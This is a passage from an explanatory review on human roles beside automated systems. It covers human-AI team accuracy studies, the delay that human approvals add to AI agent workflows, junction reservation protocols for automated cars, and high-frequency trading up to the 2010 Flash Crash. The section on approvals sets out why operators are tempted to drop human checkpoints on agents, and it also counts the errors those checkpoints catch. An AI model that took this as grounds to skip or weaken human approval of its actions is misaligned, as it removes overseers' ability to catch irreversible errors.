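In this model, a person who knew the overlap and weighed everything correctly would never do worse than either party, so the losses come from how people use the evidence. In the question-answering experiment, the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out the possibility that people ignored it completely. Underweighting therefore probably caused most of the losses in that experiment.

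Even perfect weighing of a person's and an AI's answers gains little if both fail on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) find in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a certain correlation between the two parties' errors, no rule that combines their answers using each party's confidence beats the better party. The remaining disagreements are then mostly cases in which both are close to guessing. This limit does not apply to teams that discuss a problem and reach an answer that neither party had at the start.

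The conditions for an AI to help are stricter when the person using it doesn't know how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that such a person can use the AI in a way that is guaranteed to help if it is at least somewhat informative and its errors tend to run opposite to the person's. If the errors tend to run in the same direction, that guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person. On forecasting and social science benchmarks, they found that the errors of people and language models tended to run in the same direction. Prompting the models to look for factors that others had missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

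When people and a model make different mistakes, combining their answers can improve accuracy, but someone has to know which answer to believe when they disagree. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and a model 65.3%. Always picking the right party in a disagreement would have raised accuracy to about 77%. In practice, giving people the AI's help changed their accuracy by only a few points in either direction, and sending each case to the party expected to do better added little.

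This problem can remain even when each party knows how reliable it is. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers parties who are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for turning their probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule practically always follows the same party. Averaging, majority votes and siding with the more confident party all fail in this way. Under the theorem, a second party can safely step in only when it is certain. Records of how both parties did on past cases can also help avoid the problem, because they show whom to trust on which cases.

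### Court reviewers who caught the AI's errors

The strongest recent argument for keeping a person involved comes from debt collection. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the court can check the paperwork and issue a default judgment for the creditor. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year to its staff, whose attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

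*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 66 law students reviewed real cases against seven legal requirements. Half of the reviews came from students with an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which recommended an answer for each requirement and highlighted the supporting passages in the court filings. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some.

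The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. In the 2024 meta-analysis, adding a person usually made results worse when the AI was stronger, as it was here. Yet students with the assistant scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. This advantage was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the students improved on the AI, but it shows no sign of the usual large loss.

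The highlighted passages may explain why. A case file runs to about 55 pages, and checking a quoted date is much quicker than finding it. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. A wrong date next to the original document is also close to the kind of obvious error that a second party can safely correct, according to Peng and colleagues' theorem. But the students had up to ten minutes per case, far more than court staff usually spend, and a newer model might leave fewer errors to catch.

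### The time an approval takes

Suppose an agent works through a chain of 20 steps at 5 seconds each, and a person must approve its work at three points, taking 120 seconds each time. The steps take 100 seconds and the approvals take 360, so the whole chain takes 460. Dropping the approvals makes the chain 4.6 times faster. If the agent becomes ten times faster, its steps take 10 seconds and the whole chain takes 370. Dropping the approvals then makes the chain 37 times faster.

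This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that dates from 1967. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The agent's steps are 100 of the 460 seconds, so p is about 0.22. Making the agent ten times faster speeds up the chain by a factor of only 1.24, and even an infinitely fast agent would raise that to just 1.28. An operator who has paid for a much faster agent and got so little from it has an obvious reason to look at the approvals next.

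*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to AI-assisted work, treating human thought about unfamiliar problems as the part that does not speed up. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested the law on teams made up only of AI agents. The teams' gains stayed within the law's upper limit but fell well below it, even on tasks that were easy to divide, so removing one bottleneck can leave others in place.

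The 5-second step is only an example. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts agent actions at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds, while *SARC* (2026) allows tens of seconds for a single call to a strong model. The gain from dropping the same three approvals varies widely across that range.

| Time per step | 20 steps | With three approvals | Gain from dropping approvals |
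|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 600 seconds | 960 seconds | 1.6 times faster |
| 5 seconds | 100 seconds | 460 seconds | 4.6 times faster |
| 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds | 370 seconds | 37 times faster |
| 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds | 362 seconds | 181 times faster |

People add little delay when the agents themselves are slow. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed an agent that took more than 40 minutes and 50 steps to set up a restricted user account. Three approvals by a person, at two minutes each, would have lengthened that job by at most 15%.

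The time saved is also six minutes in every row of the table. For someone who needs one report by the afternoon, six minutes may not matter, however fast the agent is. In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), slow execution was a critical obstacle for only 14.8% of deployed agents and a marginal problem for 59.3%. The survey asked about the agents' own delays, not approvals, but it suggests that many users can wait. Voice agents were an exception because they have to keep up with a conversation.

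An operator with many jobs can let agents start new chains while others await approval. The reviewer's attention then limits how many chains can be completed. If each chain needs three approvals and each approval takes two minutes, one person can handle ten chains an hour, however fast the agents are. To raise that limit, the operator can hire more reviewers, require fewer approvals, or require none.

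### What accuracy and speed leave out

The delay calculation counts the time that approvals add but not the errors they prevent. Three approvals add 360 seconds to each chain. If they prevent an error in one chain out of a hundred, and that error would take ten hours to repair, they save as much time as they add. If an error can't be repaired, such as a payment to a thief, approvals might be worth the wait even if they prevent one much less often.

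Average accuracy can hide rare, severe errors too. In the default-judgment study, 11 of the 204 cases each group reviewed had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment altogether. Unaided students correctly identified whether such a defect was present in 81% of cases, and students with the assistant did so in 90%. The unaided students caught eight of the 11 defective cases, and those with the assistant caught nine. Approving every case without reading it would have scored 95%, higher than either group, but missed all 11.

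Neither measure shows who answers for a mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. In those cases, the useful comparison is between the human-AI combination and a person working alone, and the combination usually did better. But a person's presence does not guarantee accountability. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 41 government policies on human oversight that found people largely cannot do the checking those policies expect, and that the policies can create a false sense of security. The measures also leave out any loss of skill and attention among the people who do the checking.

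Accuracy also requires an agreed right answer. Researchers can check a date of last payment against a document, but there is no agreed answer for how much risk a patient should accept or what a family should spend its money on. If the person drops out of such a decision, someone else's goals may replace theirs, and an accuracy score would not show the change. Even where a right answer exists, people may disagree about how much delay it is worth. A creditor gains from a quick default judgment, but a wrong one harms the defendant, and in Los Angeles only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond.

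## Connected vehicles and the cost of sharing the road with human drivers

A slow or mistaken driver affects other drivers, whereas a slow or mistaken person working on a case with an AI system mostly affects that one case. A driver who keeps a long gap takes up road that others could have used, and a junction run by software has to hold space open for a human driver whose next move it can't predict. The more road space is lost in these ways, the more reason road authorities and car makers have to keep human drivers out. The amount lost depends a good deal on what the vehicles transmit.

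### What vehicles transmit

The American standard SAE J2735 defines message formats for vehicles and roadside equipment. Its core format, the Basic Safety Message, gives a vehicle's position, speed, heading, acceleration, steering angle, brake status and size. Vehicles typically broadcast it ten times a second. The European counterpart, the Cooperative Awareness Message, carries much the same information. A car sends it between one and ten times a second, more often when turning or changing speed. A separate European message warns of hazards such as a broken-down vehicle. All three messages are announcements that require no reply and commit no one to any action.

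A further standard, SAE J3216, covers messages that do more. It sorts cooperation on the road into four classes:

- **status-sharing**, in which a vehicle reports where it is and what it senses;
- **intent-sharing**, in which it reports what it plans to do;
- **agreement-seeking**, in which vehicles exchange messages to settle on a joint plan;
- **prescriptive**, in which one party gives directions and the other follows them.

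People already exchange all four classes of message without radios. Brake lights share status, turn signals share intent, a wave at a merge seeks agreement, and a police officer's raised hand tells drivers what to do. With a radio and a dashboard warning, a human driver can also use status and intent messages, but negotiating by radio is much harder while driving.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has tried the last two classes on a test track. FHWA's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* describes a run in which two cars recognised each other and negotiated to form a platoon, a line of vehicles that coordinate their speed. The lead car then requested the platooning rules from a cloud service, which sent all the vehicles a speed and a set of rules.

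### Rules and deployment in late 2026

The United States set aside radio spectrum for connected vehicles in 1999 but took some of it back in 2020 for Wi-Fi and similar uses, according to the congressional audit office GAO (2022). The law firm Crowell's *Automobile Manufacturers and Technology Companies Push FCC* says the loss was 45 of the original 75 megahertz and that hardly anyone had used the first radio standard. Its successor, C-V2X (cellular vehicle-to-everything), adapts mobile phone technology so that vehicles can also signal each other directly. The American regulator's final rules, adopted in November 2024, permit C-V2X equipment but do not require it. ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025) reports that deployers no longer need temporary waivers. The US road safety agency proposed in 2016 to make vehicle-to-vehicle radio compulsory, but the proposal did not become a rule, according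 to *Practical Considerations for Deployers of V2X* (2021).

The EU's 2019 vehicle safety law required new cars to have automatic emergency braking, but not a radio link to other cars. That same year, member states blocked a European Commission regulation that favoured a Wi-Fi-based radio standard. Europe has since become neutral between that standard and its rival, C-V2X, which Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen have chosen for future development, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper.

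China is closer to a mandate. In July 2026 its transport ministry published a draft national standard that would require all new commercial buses and coaches, lorries and tractor-trailers to leave the factory with a C-V2X terminal, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. An unnamed industry source told 范 that officials had also started work on a compulsory standard for vehicles more generally, but no draft of that standard has appeared. In the first half of 2026, 344,000 new passenger cars came with C-V2X as standard, or 4.03% of the market.

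India may be the first country to require C-V2X in all motor vehicles. 范 reports that a government notice of July 2026 sets out a plan to do so from October 2028, with two-wheelers included. Haberler's *Araçtan Araca İletişimde Yeni Dönem* (2026) describes a phased start, with requirements for newly built vehicles from 2027.

A supplier quoted by 范 said that some car makers saw C-V2X as a weaker selling point than a large screen. That view is reasonable while few cars have C-V2X. If 4.03% of all cars on the road carried a terminal, two cars chosen at random would both have one about once in 600 cases. The true share is lower, because older cars mostly lack the equipment. Each new terminal makes the others more useful, but its buyer gets little of that benefit, which is a standard argument for a mandate.

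### Why one human driver can lengthen two gaps

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts speed to maintain it. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio link, so the following car can respond to the leader's braking without waiting for the distance to shrink. It can therefore follow more closely.

An idealised calculation shows how much this could be worth. Suppose that cars in a busy lane normally pass a fixed point 1.8 seconds apart. An equipped car can halve this to 0.9 seconds, but only if the car in front is also equipped and so transmits. Let p be the penetration rate, which is the share of cars that carry the technology, and suppose that equipped cars are scattered at random. The chance that a car and the one ahead are both equipped is p², so the average spacing in seconds is

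0.9p² + 1.8(1 − p²) = 1.8 − 0.9p².

An hour has 3,600 seconds, which gives a lane capacity of

3600 / (1.8 − 0.9p²)

vehicles an hour. That is 2,000 with no equipped cars, 2,286 when half are equipped, 3,361 at 90% and 4,000 when all are. The first tenth of cars to get the equipment adds only 10 vehicles an hour, while the last tenth adds 639. An authority that has reached 90% would therefore gain far more from converting or removing the remaining human-driven cars than it gained from any earlier tenth.

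Much of this pressure comes from human-driven cars' lack of a transmitter rather than from how people drive. Human drivers keep a long gap, and an equipped car behind one must do the same because it receives no signal. If human-driven cars carried a simple transmitter, every equipped car could follow closely whatever was in front of it, and the p² in the formula would become p. Capacity would rise from 2,286 to 2,667 vehicles an hour with 50% of cars equipped, and from 3,361 to 3,636 with 90%. The last tenth would then add 364 vehicles an hour instead of 639, so a cheap radio would remove a large part of the reason to exclude human drivers while leaving them at the wheel.

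### What simulations and track tests add

The formula leaves out lane changes, slip roads and differences between drivers. *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes two traffic simulators that include them, which teams in Berkeley and Delft built separately. Both teams calibrated their models of human driving against traffic on a 13-mile stretch of freeway near Sacramento. The table compares the formula's results with the capacities, in vehicles per lane per hour, that the teams found on a simulated four-lane freeway without slip-road traffic.

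| Share of cars equipped | Formula, only equipped cars transmit | Formula, all cars transmit | Berkeley simulator | Delft simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,120 | 2,124 |
| 20% | 2,041 | 2,222 | 2,209 | 2,222 |
| 40% | 2,174 | 2,500 | 2,415 | 2,353 |
| 60% | 2,439 | 2,857 | 2,723 | 2,620 |
| 80% | 2,941 | 3,333 | 3,106 | 3,092 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,465 | 3,824 |

In both simulators, only equipped cars transmitted, so the second column is the relevant comparison. The simulated gains also grow as more cars are equipped, but less steeply than in the formula. Equipping the last fifth of cars adds about four times as much as equipping the first fifth in the Berkeley simulator, and more than seven times as much in the Delft one. The top figure is uncertain because the same study's summary gives a maximum of only 3,080.

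Earlier simulations by the Berkeley programme, including one by Steven Shladover and colleagues in 2012, found that ordinary adaptive cruise control did little to increase road capacity even when most cars had it. Liu and colleagues cite a potential rise from 2,200 to almost 4,000 vehicles an hour for the cooperative version, which links cars by radio. The radio link therefore matters more for capacity than automatic acceleration and braking.

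Transmitters in human-driven cars raised capacity less in simulation than the formula suggests. With 40% of cars equipped, giving all the others a transmitter raised capacity from 2,415 to 2,492, or about 3%, while the formula gives a 15% increase. A planner should not count on the larger number.

Traffic joining from slip roads can eliminate the gain when few cars are equipped. In the Delft simulator, with 1,200 or more vehicles an hour joining the freeway, average delay was 8% to 9% higher with 20% of cars equipped than with none. Liu and colleagues think this is because drivers have to switch the system off to let others merge, and then fall back to a long gap. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, delay was 88% lower with 80% of cars equipped than with none.

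Long strings of equipped cars can also block other equipped cars. When every car was equipped and strings were one second apart, raising the maximum string length from 15 cars to 25 cut the flow from 3,465 to 2,824 vehicles per lane per hour, because cars could not find a space to get in or out.

Physical tests have been much smaller. US DOT's *Test and Evaluation of Vehicle Platooning Proof-Of-Concept* (2019) describes a federal project that ran a five-car platoon on a closed track in July 2016. The lead car controlled its speed while one to four followers controlled their gaps. A later study of three-truck platoons, summarised in US DOT's *Microsimulation Results Show That Truck Platoons Equipped With Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021), found that throughput rose by nearly 6% on congested freeway sections, but that figure also came from simulation. A track test with five cars can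 show whether the controls work, but not how traffic flows when thousands of equipped cars share a freeway with human drivers, which no one can test until many people own such cars.

### Booking a way through a junction

Cars in a platoon still follow one another in a lane. At a junction their paths cross, and the possible gain from coordination is larger, because software can let cars through gaps that no traffic light could use safely. Sharon and Stone (2017), in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, set out the reservation system that Dresner and Stone had designed as a sequence of messages:

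1. An approaching car sends the junction manager a request with its size, predicted arrival time, speed, acceleration, and the lanes it will arrive and leave by.
2. The manager simulates the car's path across the junction.
3. If the path is free, the manager reserves it and sends an approval.
4. If not, it sends a rejection, and the car may ask again after a set time.
5. A car with an approval must arrive and cross as the reservation specifies, within a margin of error. A car without one may not enter.
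6. Once across, the car reports that it has left.

To check a path, the manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles, 24 by 24 in the simulations by Dresner and Stone, and follows the car's crossing one moment at a time. It rejects the request if any tile the car needs is taken at that moment. Each car can hold only one reservation, which it may change or cancel. A lost message delays the car but does not make the crossing less safe, because a car that receives no reply stays out of the junction.

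In a simulation with only automated cars, this produced almost no delay, and the junction could handle several times as much traffic as one with lights before queues grew without limit. Such results probably overstate real performance somewhat. Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), in *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, surveyed the designs that followed and found none that set a deadline for the computer to work out the crossings, though a real intersection manager would have only seconds. They also found that few of these designs could accommodate human-driven vehicles at all.

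### Letting human drivers through

In Dresner and Stone's variant with working traffic lights, an automated car may cross on red if it can get a reservation that avoids every path open to traffic with a green light. The intersection manager has no data on where the human drivers are, so it treats all of those paths as occupied.

Under that precaution, when all lanes from the south have a green light, cars from other directions can book little except a right turn, which human drivers in the United States can usually make on red anyway. Sharon and Stone therefore conclude that the system brings little or no improvement over ordinary lights until more than 90% of vehicles are automated. Dresner and Stone had earlier reported that average delay fell at every stage of adoption, but they too found that the large drop came only at the end.

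The drop came from giving a green light to one lane at a time instead of a whole road, which the manager did once fewer than 10% of drivers were human. This left far more of the junction free for reservations, but each human driver had to wait while every other lane had its turn. With 5% human drivers and light traffic, those drivers waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights. In heavy traffic they waited less, because ordinary lights would have left everyone in a growing queue. Dresner and Stone argue that the benefit to the other 95% "far outweighs this cost". They also count the difference as another incentive to switch to an automated car.

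They are right by their own measure, the average over all vehicles. But when 95% of vehicles are automated, that average barely reflects how the other 5% fare, and their drivers may well include the people least able to buy a new car. Human drivers in this design still have a channel and a turn, but they get worse service because there are few of them.

### An advantage by design

Sharon and Stone wanted a system that would be useful long before 90%, a level that forecasters they cite did not expect before 2045. Their hybrid protocol adds detectors, such as cameras or loops in the road, to count the vehicles in each lane. The manager compares each count with the number of cars in that lane that have requested a reservation. If there are more vehicles than requests, it treats at least one vehicle as human-driven and keeps the paths from that lane clear. If the numbers match, it can let other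 cars reserve routes across those paths, even while that lane has a green light.

A communication error can make the manager treat an automated car as human-driven, which only wastes space. Treating a human-driven car as automated is more dangerous, but this can't happen as long as the detectors count correctly and nobody changes lanes late. The protocol therefore forbids human drivers to change lanes near the junction. It also stops automated cars from booking more than 3.5 seconds ahead, so that the detectors have time to register any approaching human driver.

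In simulation, automated cars had shorter delays even when they made up only 1% of traffic, but queues and total flow were no better than with ordinary traffic lights until that share passed about 10%. The first buyers would get through the junction faster, with little benefit to traffic as a whole.

Sharon and Stone's design goals include a "relative advantage" for automated cars, which they assume are safer and more efficient, to encourage drivers to switch. They tested different turning rules for human drivers and automated cars. Under the strictest rules for people, each lane allowed a human driver only one movement: left, straight on or right. Automated cars could choose among several from the same lane. This gave automated cars the shortest delays in most conditions, and Sharon and Stone recommend it to anyone who wants to encourage adoption while up to 10% of cars are automated.

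The alternative was to give both groups the same, more flexible rules. The table shows how many vehicles an hour then crossed a busy four-way junction, with 600 an hour arriving in each lane.

| Share of automated cars | Same flexible rules for all | Strict rules for people, free choice for automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary lights) | 6,242 | 4,983 |
| 10% | 6,309 | 5,075 |
| 50% | 6,514 | 5,804 |

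When 10% of cars were automated, favouring them reduced the traffic the junction handled by about a fifth. Nearly all of that loss came from the restriction on human drivers rather than from the drivers themselves, since it was just as large with no automated cars on the road. The rules made the junction worse for almost everyone, and a city that introduced them would speed up the adoption of automated cars but lengthen queues.

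That might still be worth it if automated cars prevent enough crashes and drivers respond to the incentive. The simulation didn't test either condition, and because it fixed the share of automated cars in advance, it can't show whether any drivers would switch.

### Automated cars that give way

Yan, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning*, argue against giving automated cars an advantage. They say it could turn the public against the technology, and that drivers mind stopping and waiting more than passengers do. They conclude that human drivers should get an even share of the benefit. They offer no survey to support either claim about people's reactions, but they show that a junction can share the benefit evenly.

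In one simulation, a side road meets a main road at a junction with priority signs and no lights. Cars on the side road can wait a long time for a gap. A central controller, trained by trial and error, can order automated cars on the main road to stop and let the side-road cars go. Human drivers need no new equipment and follow the signs they already know, which still apply if the controller fails.

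With 10% of cars automated and moderately heavy traffic, the share of side-road vehicles that got through during the simulated hour rose from 74.3% to 95.6%, and their median travel time fell by 61%. This improvement added about 13 seconds to the average travel time of automated cars on the main road, but almost nothing to that of human drivers there. This delay shrank as more cars became automated.

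In heavy traffic, a learned traffic-light controller still did slightly better than the courteous cars when they made up 10% of vehicles. From 30%, the courteous cars did better. The two sets of figures show that human drivers need not be the ones who wait, but not which approach moves more traffic, because the junction differs from Sharon and Stone's. Yan and colleagues also assume that the controller knows the position, speed and route of every nearby vehicle, including human-driven ones, which is much more information than a count of cars in each lane.

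The two designs also give buyers different incentives. Sharon and Stone's rules let an early buyer get through faster than the neighbours, while Yan and colleagues' rules make an early buyer on the main road wait at a junction so that others can go first. A road authority could impose the second design, but a car maker competing for customers has a reason to prefer the first.

### Whether the gains level off

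Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, trained a controller to manage traffic lights and the use of lanes. They conclude that performance improves until about 60% of cars are automated, then levels off or slips, and they suggest that shares of 50% to 70% may deliver most of the benefits of automation. If so, there would be little reason to remove the last human drivers.

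The paper's results only weakly support this. The simulation ran 20 times at each of six shares of automated cars. Total delay was lowest at 20%, not 60%, and at 100% it was within about 2% of its level with no automated cars. The number of vehicles getting through hardly changed across the six settings. The 60% setting had the best combined score for delay, safety and fairness, but that score was 341.6, compared with 344.5 for no automated cars (lower is better), and scores at each setting typically varied by 200 or more between runs. In a different experiment in the same paper, delay fell by 65.9% between no automated cars and all automated cars, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

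The design also limits what automation could achieve, because automated cars still have to wait at traffic lights. They react faster and follow more closely than human drivers, but they can't reserve a path through the junction during a red light, which is how the reservation system gets its large gains. A plateau under traffic lights would therefore not show that gains also level off at junctions with reservations. In existing simulations of both reservations and cooperative cruise control, the largest gains instead come near full automation.

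### Separate lanes and bans on human driving

Reserving lanes for equipped cars is a compromise between mixing all traffic and banning human drivers. Under the lane formula, its effect on capacity depends on how many lanes are reserved. If half the cars on a four-lane road are equipped and only equipped cars transmit, the road carries about 9,140 vehicles an hour when all the cars mix at random. If one lane is reserved for equipped cars and the rest of them mix with everyone else, the total rises to about 10,090. But if two lanes are reserved, human drivers can use only the other two, which carry 2,000 vehicles an hour each. With equal numbers of each kind of car, the total falls to 8,000, and the reserved lanes are half empty while human drivers queue.

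Liu and colleagues simulated a four-lane road with one lane reserved when 40% of cars were equipped, two at 60% and three at 80%. They conclude that reserved lanes help most at 40% and 60%, but the capacity they list at 40% is the same with or without a reserved lane (2,415), and at 60% it is lower with two reserved lanes (2,612 against 2,723). Capacity rises only at 80%, and only slightly. They also report that reserved lanes eased congestion where slip roads join, so they may be more useful there than on open road.

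The law may allow such lanes. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* examines the question for Spain, where roads are public property that all citizens may use equally, as part of their freedom of movement. Authorities can still treat vehicles differently for an objective reason, as when they keep heavy lorries or polluting cars off certain streets. By this reasoning, they could also reserve some roads for fully automated vehicles to ease traffic or prevent accidents, at least where another route exists. A junction that only paying cars can cross would go too far. The paper proposes that a car whose owner won't pay should be able to cross for free after a longer wait, or take another route for free.

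A general ban on human driving would leave people who want to drive no other route. Such a ban is usually justified by safety, not traffic flow. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that once driverless cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, it will be hard to justify letting anyone drive by hand. That argument applies even on an empty road, where a human driver delays nobody, and it depends on crash rates, which none of these traffic simulations measure. The argument from traffic flow is weaker, because transmitters, detectors and automated cars programmed to be courteous can each recover part of the traffic flow lost to human drivers, and a ban would take away a freedom many people value to recover the rest.

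Dresner and Stone point out that pedestrians and cyclists would still have to cross city junctions even if human drivers were banned. They propose push-button signals that alert the junction manager and hold traffic long enough for a person to cross. Each press closes part of the junction to reservations, much as a green light for human drivers does.

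## Automated trading at speeds people cannot match

Most financial exchanges process each order as soon as it arrives, so a trader who reacts a fraction of a second late can lose money to one who acted sooner on the same news. As a result, programs now do much of the trading. Some of the best evidence on what people can and can't do around fast machines comes from two days when these programs went wrong.

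### How the order book rewards speed

An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. In the usual design, called a continuous limit order book, a new order trades at once if it matches a standing offer and otherwise joins the list. Offers at the best price trade first, and offers at the same price trade in the order they arrived. Market makers post offers to both buy and sell, and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread, from customers who want to trade immediately.

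Suppose a share is worth $100.00, and Mary, a human market maker, offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.99 and to sell 1,000 at $100.01. She earns a cent a share from each ordinary customer, or $10 on 1,000 shares. Then a public announcement raises the value of the share to $100.10.

1. At time zero, the news reaches Mary and a trading program together.
2. After 50 microseconds (millionths of a second), the program's order to buy 1,000 shares at $100.01 reaches the exchange and trades with Mary's offer.
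3. After 250,000 microseconds, or a quarter of a second, Mary's cancellation arrives, too late.

The program has gained the $90 that Mary lost. She may have known the new value exactly from the news, but her offer was still on the list when the program's order came in. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) describes this as the sniping of stale quotes, a form of latency arbitrage, or profiting from tiny differences in reaction time.

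Mary could protect herself by charging more. Suppose she earns s cents per share from ordinary customers, and four of them trade with her between one ten-cent jump and the next. She earns 4s from the customers and loses 10 − s to the sniping program, so she breaks even when s is 2 cents. A market-making program that cancels in time on half of the jumps loses half as much to snipers, so it breaks even when 4s = ½(10 − s), which is about 1.1 cents. It can therefore offer customers a better price, and because the best price trades first, they go to it instead of Mary. She is still exposed to losses from sniping but no longer has the customer income that covered them.

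High-frequency trading firms, which use very fast computers to place and cancel orders, had taken over market making on most trading venues by the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Early studies found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative, so ordinary investors could gain when human market makers left.

### What the races cost

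A market-making program still has to be faster than other programs. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a $300 million private investment in 2010 that paid for a faster cable between Chicago and New York. Each firm has to spend on speed because its rivals do, but if they all get faster, nobody gains an advantage. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which investors pay through wider spreads.

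These races can't be seen in ordinary market data, which include only the winner. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also uses records of the losers' failed attempts to trade or cancel orders. The data, described in NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, consist of 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in autumn 2015.

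Trading machines raced each other about once a minute in the shares of each large company in the FTSE 100 index. These races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, which is at least 25,000 times as long as such a race, so people cannot compete. Most firms' machines had little part in the races either, since six firms accounted for over 80% of all wins and losses.

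The average race was worth only about half a price tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about half a basis point of the value traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year, and calculate that a market design without such races would cut the cost of making an immediate trade by 17%. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange in one season more than a decade ago. The estimate can be right even if high-frequency trading has made markets cheaper overall, because investors may still be paying more than necessary.

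### People against agents in the laboratory

In the first controlled trading experiments between people and software agents, researchers at IBM slowed the agents down so that people had a reasonable chance to take part. Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) found in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* that the agents consistently made much larger gains than the people. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011), a review for the British government, gives the details.

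Each of the six experiments had equal numbers of people and agents, and anyone could make or accept an offer at any time. Each trader had a private limit price. For example, a buyer who could pay up to $1.50 and bought at $1.00 made 50 cents. The agents followed one of two strategies. In one, they raised or lowered their profit margins as other traders' offers succeeded or failed. In the other, they used recent trades to estimate how likely someone was to accept each price, and chose the price with the best combination of likelihood and profit.

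In five experiments the agents woke about once a second and whenever anyone made an offer or a trade. In the sixth they woke about every five seconds and after trades. The agents did better than the people in every experiment. Their average profit was 10,381 units, 41% more than the people's 7,358.

The researchers compared these profits with what each group would have made if every trade had been at the price that balances supply and demand. People made 87.6% of that amount and agents made 102.6%. A group can exceed 100% only by trading at better prices than that, so part of the agents' profit came from people who sold too cheaply or paid too much.

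De Luca and Cliff, in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux* (2011), repeated the test with six people and six agents at a time. Across four experiments, the agents made about 22% more than the people. Their lead was 5% and 11% in the two experiments with a strategy IBM had used, and about 35% in the two with a newer one. But with the newer agents, all the traders together made only 92% to 94% of the possible profit, compared with 98% in the other two experiments. The newer agents took a larger share of a smaller total, which is a reason not to judge how well a market works by how much its agents earn.

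The government review also reports new experiments, in which people outperformed agents. Traders received a new order about every 30 seconds instead of a fresh batch at the start of each round, and they could work on several orders at once. Over ten experiments with students and finance professionals, people made 95% of their theoretical profit and agents 90%, a statistically significant difference. People tended to post an offer and wait for someone to accept it, while agents often rushed to accept whatever was available. The reviewers suggest that agents may have done better in earlier experiments because of how those experiments were designed, but add that the design of their own experiments may also explain their result. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) likewise found in *Speed traps* that agents outperformed people only in balanced markets, with the same number of people and agents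 on each side.

Even in the slower market, fast agents sometimes left people out. In the student experiments with fast agents, more than a quarter of all trades took place between two agents within two seconds of a new order, while people most often traded about five seconds after an order arrived. When the researchers let agents act only every ten seconds, the share of these quick trades between agents fell and prices seemed to stay closer to the balancing price, but the researchers ran only two such experiments.

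The laboratory results therefore don't show whether people trade worse than machines when they have time to think, which they often lack on a real exchange.

### What work remained for people

When electronic matching replaced the trading floor, people no longer had to shout offers or find someone to accept them. The British review cites estimates that programs carried out about half of trades on major European stock exchanges in 2011 and nearly three-quarters on American ones. It also notes that traders never know whether the other party is a person, because trading is anonymous.

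People still decided what a fund should own and when it should sell. Dealers still negotiated privately with their customers, and according to the same review, people predominated in this part of the market while computers only did supporting calculations. People also chose the programs that carried out large orders, set their limits, installed the software, watched it run and cleaned up after mistakes. These jobs took place before or after the trade, or at a distance from it, a shift described in other automated systems as moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop."

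### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a large trader decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, citing the official investigation, reports that the trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The trader could instead have arranged a private block sale, given the job to a broker or managed the orders in person.

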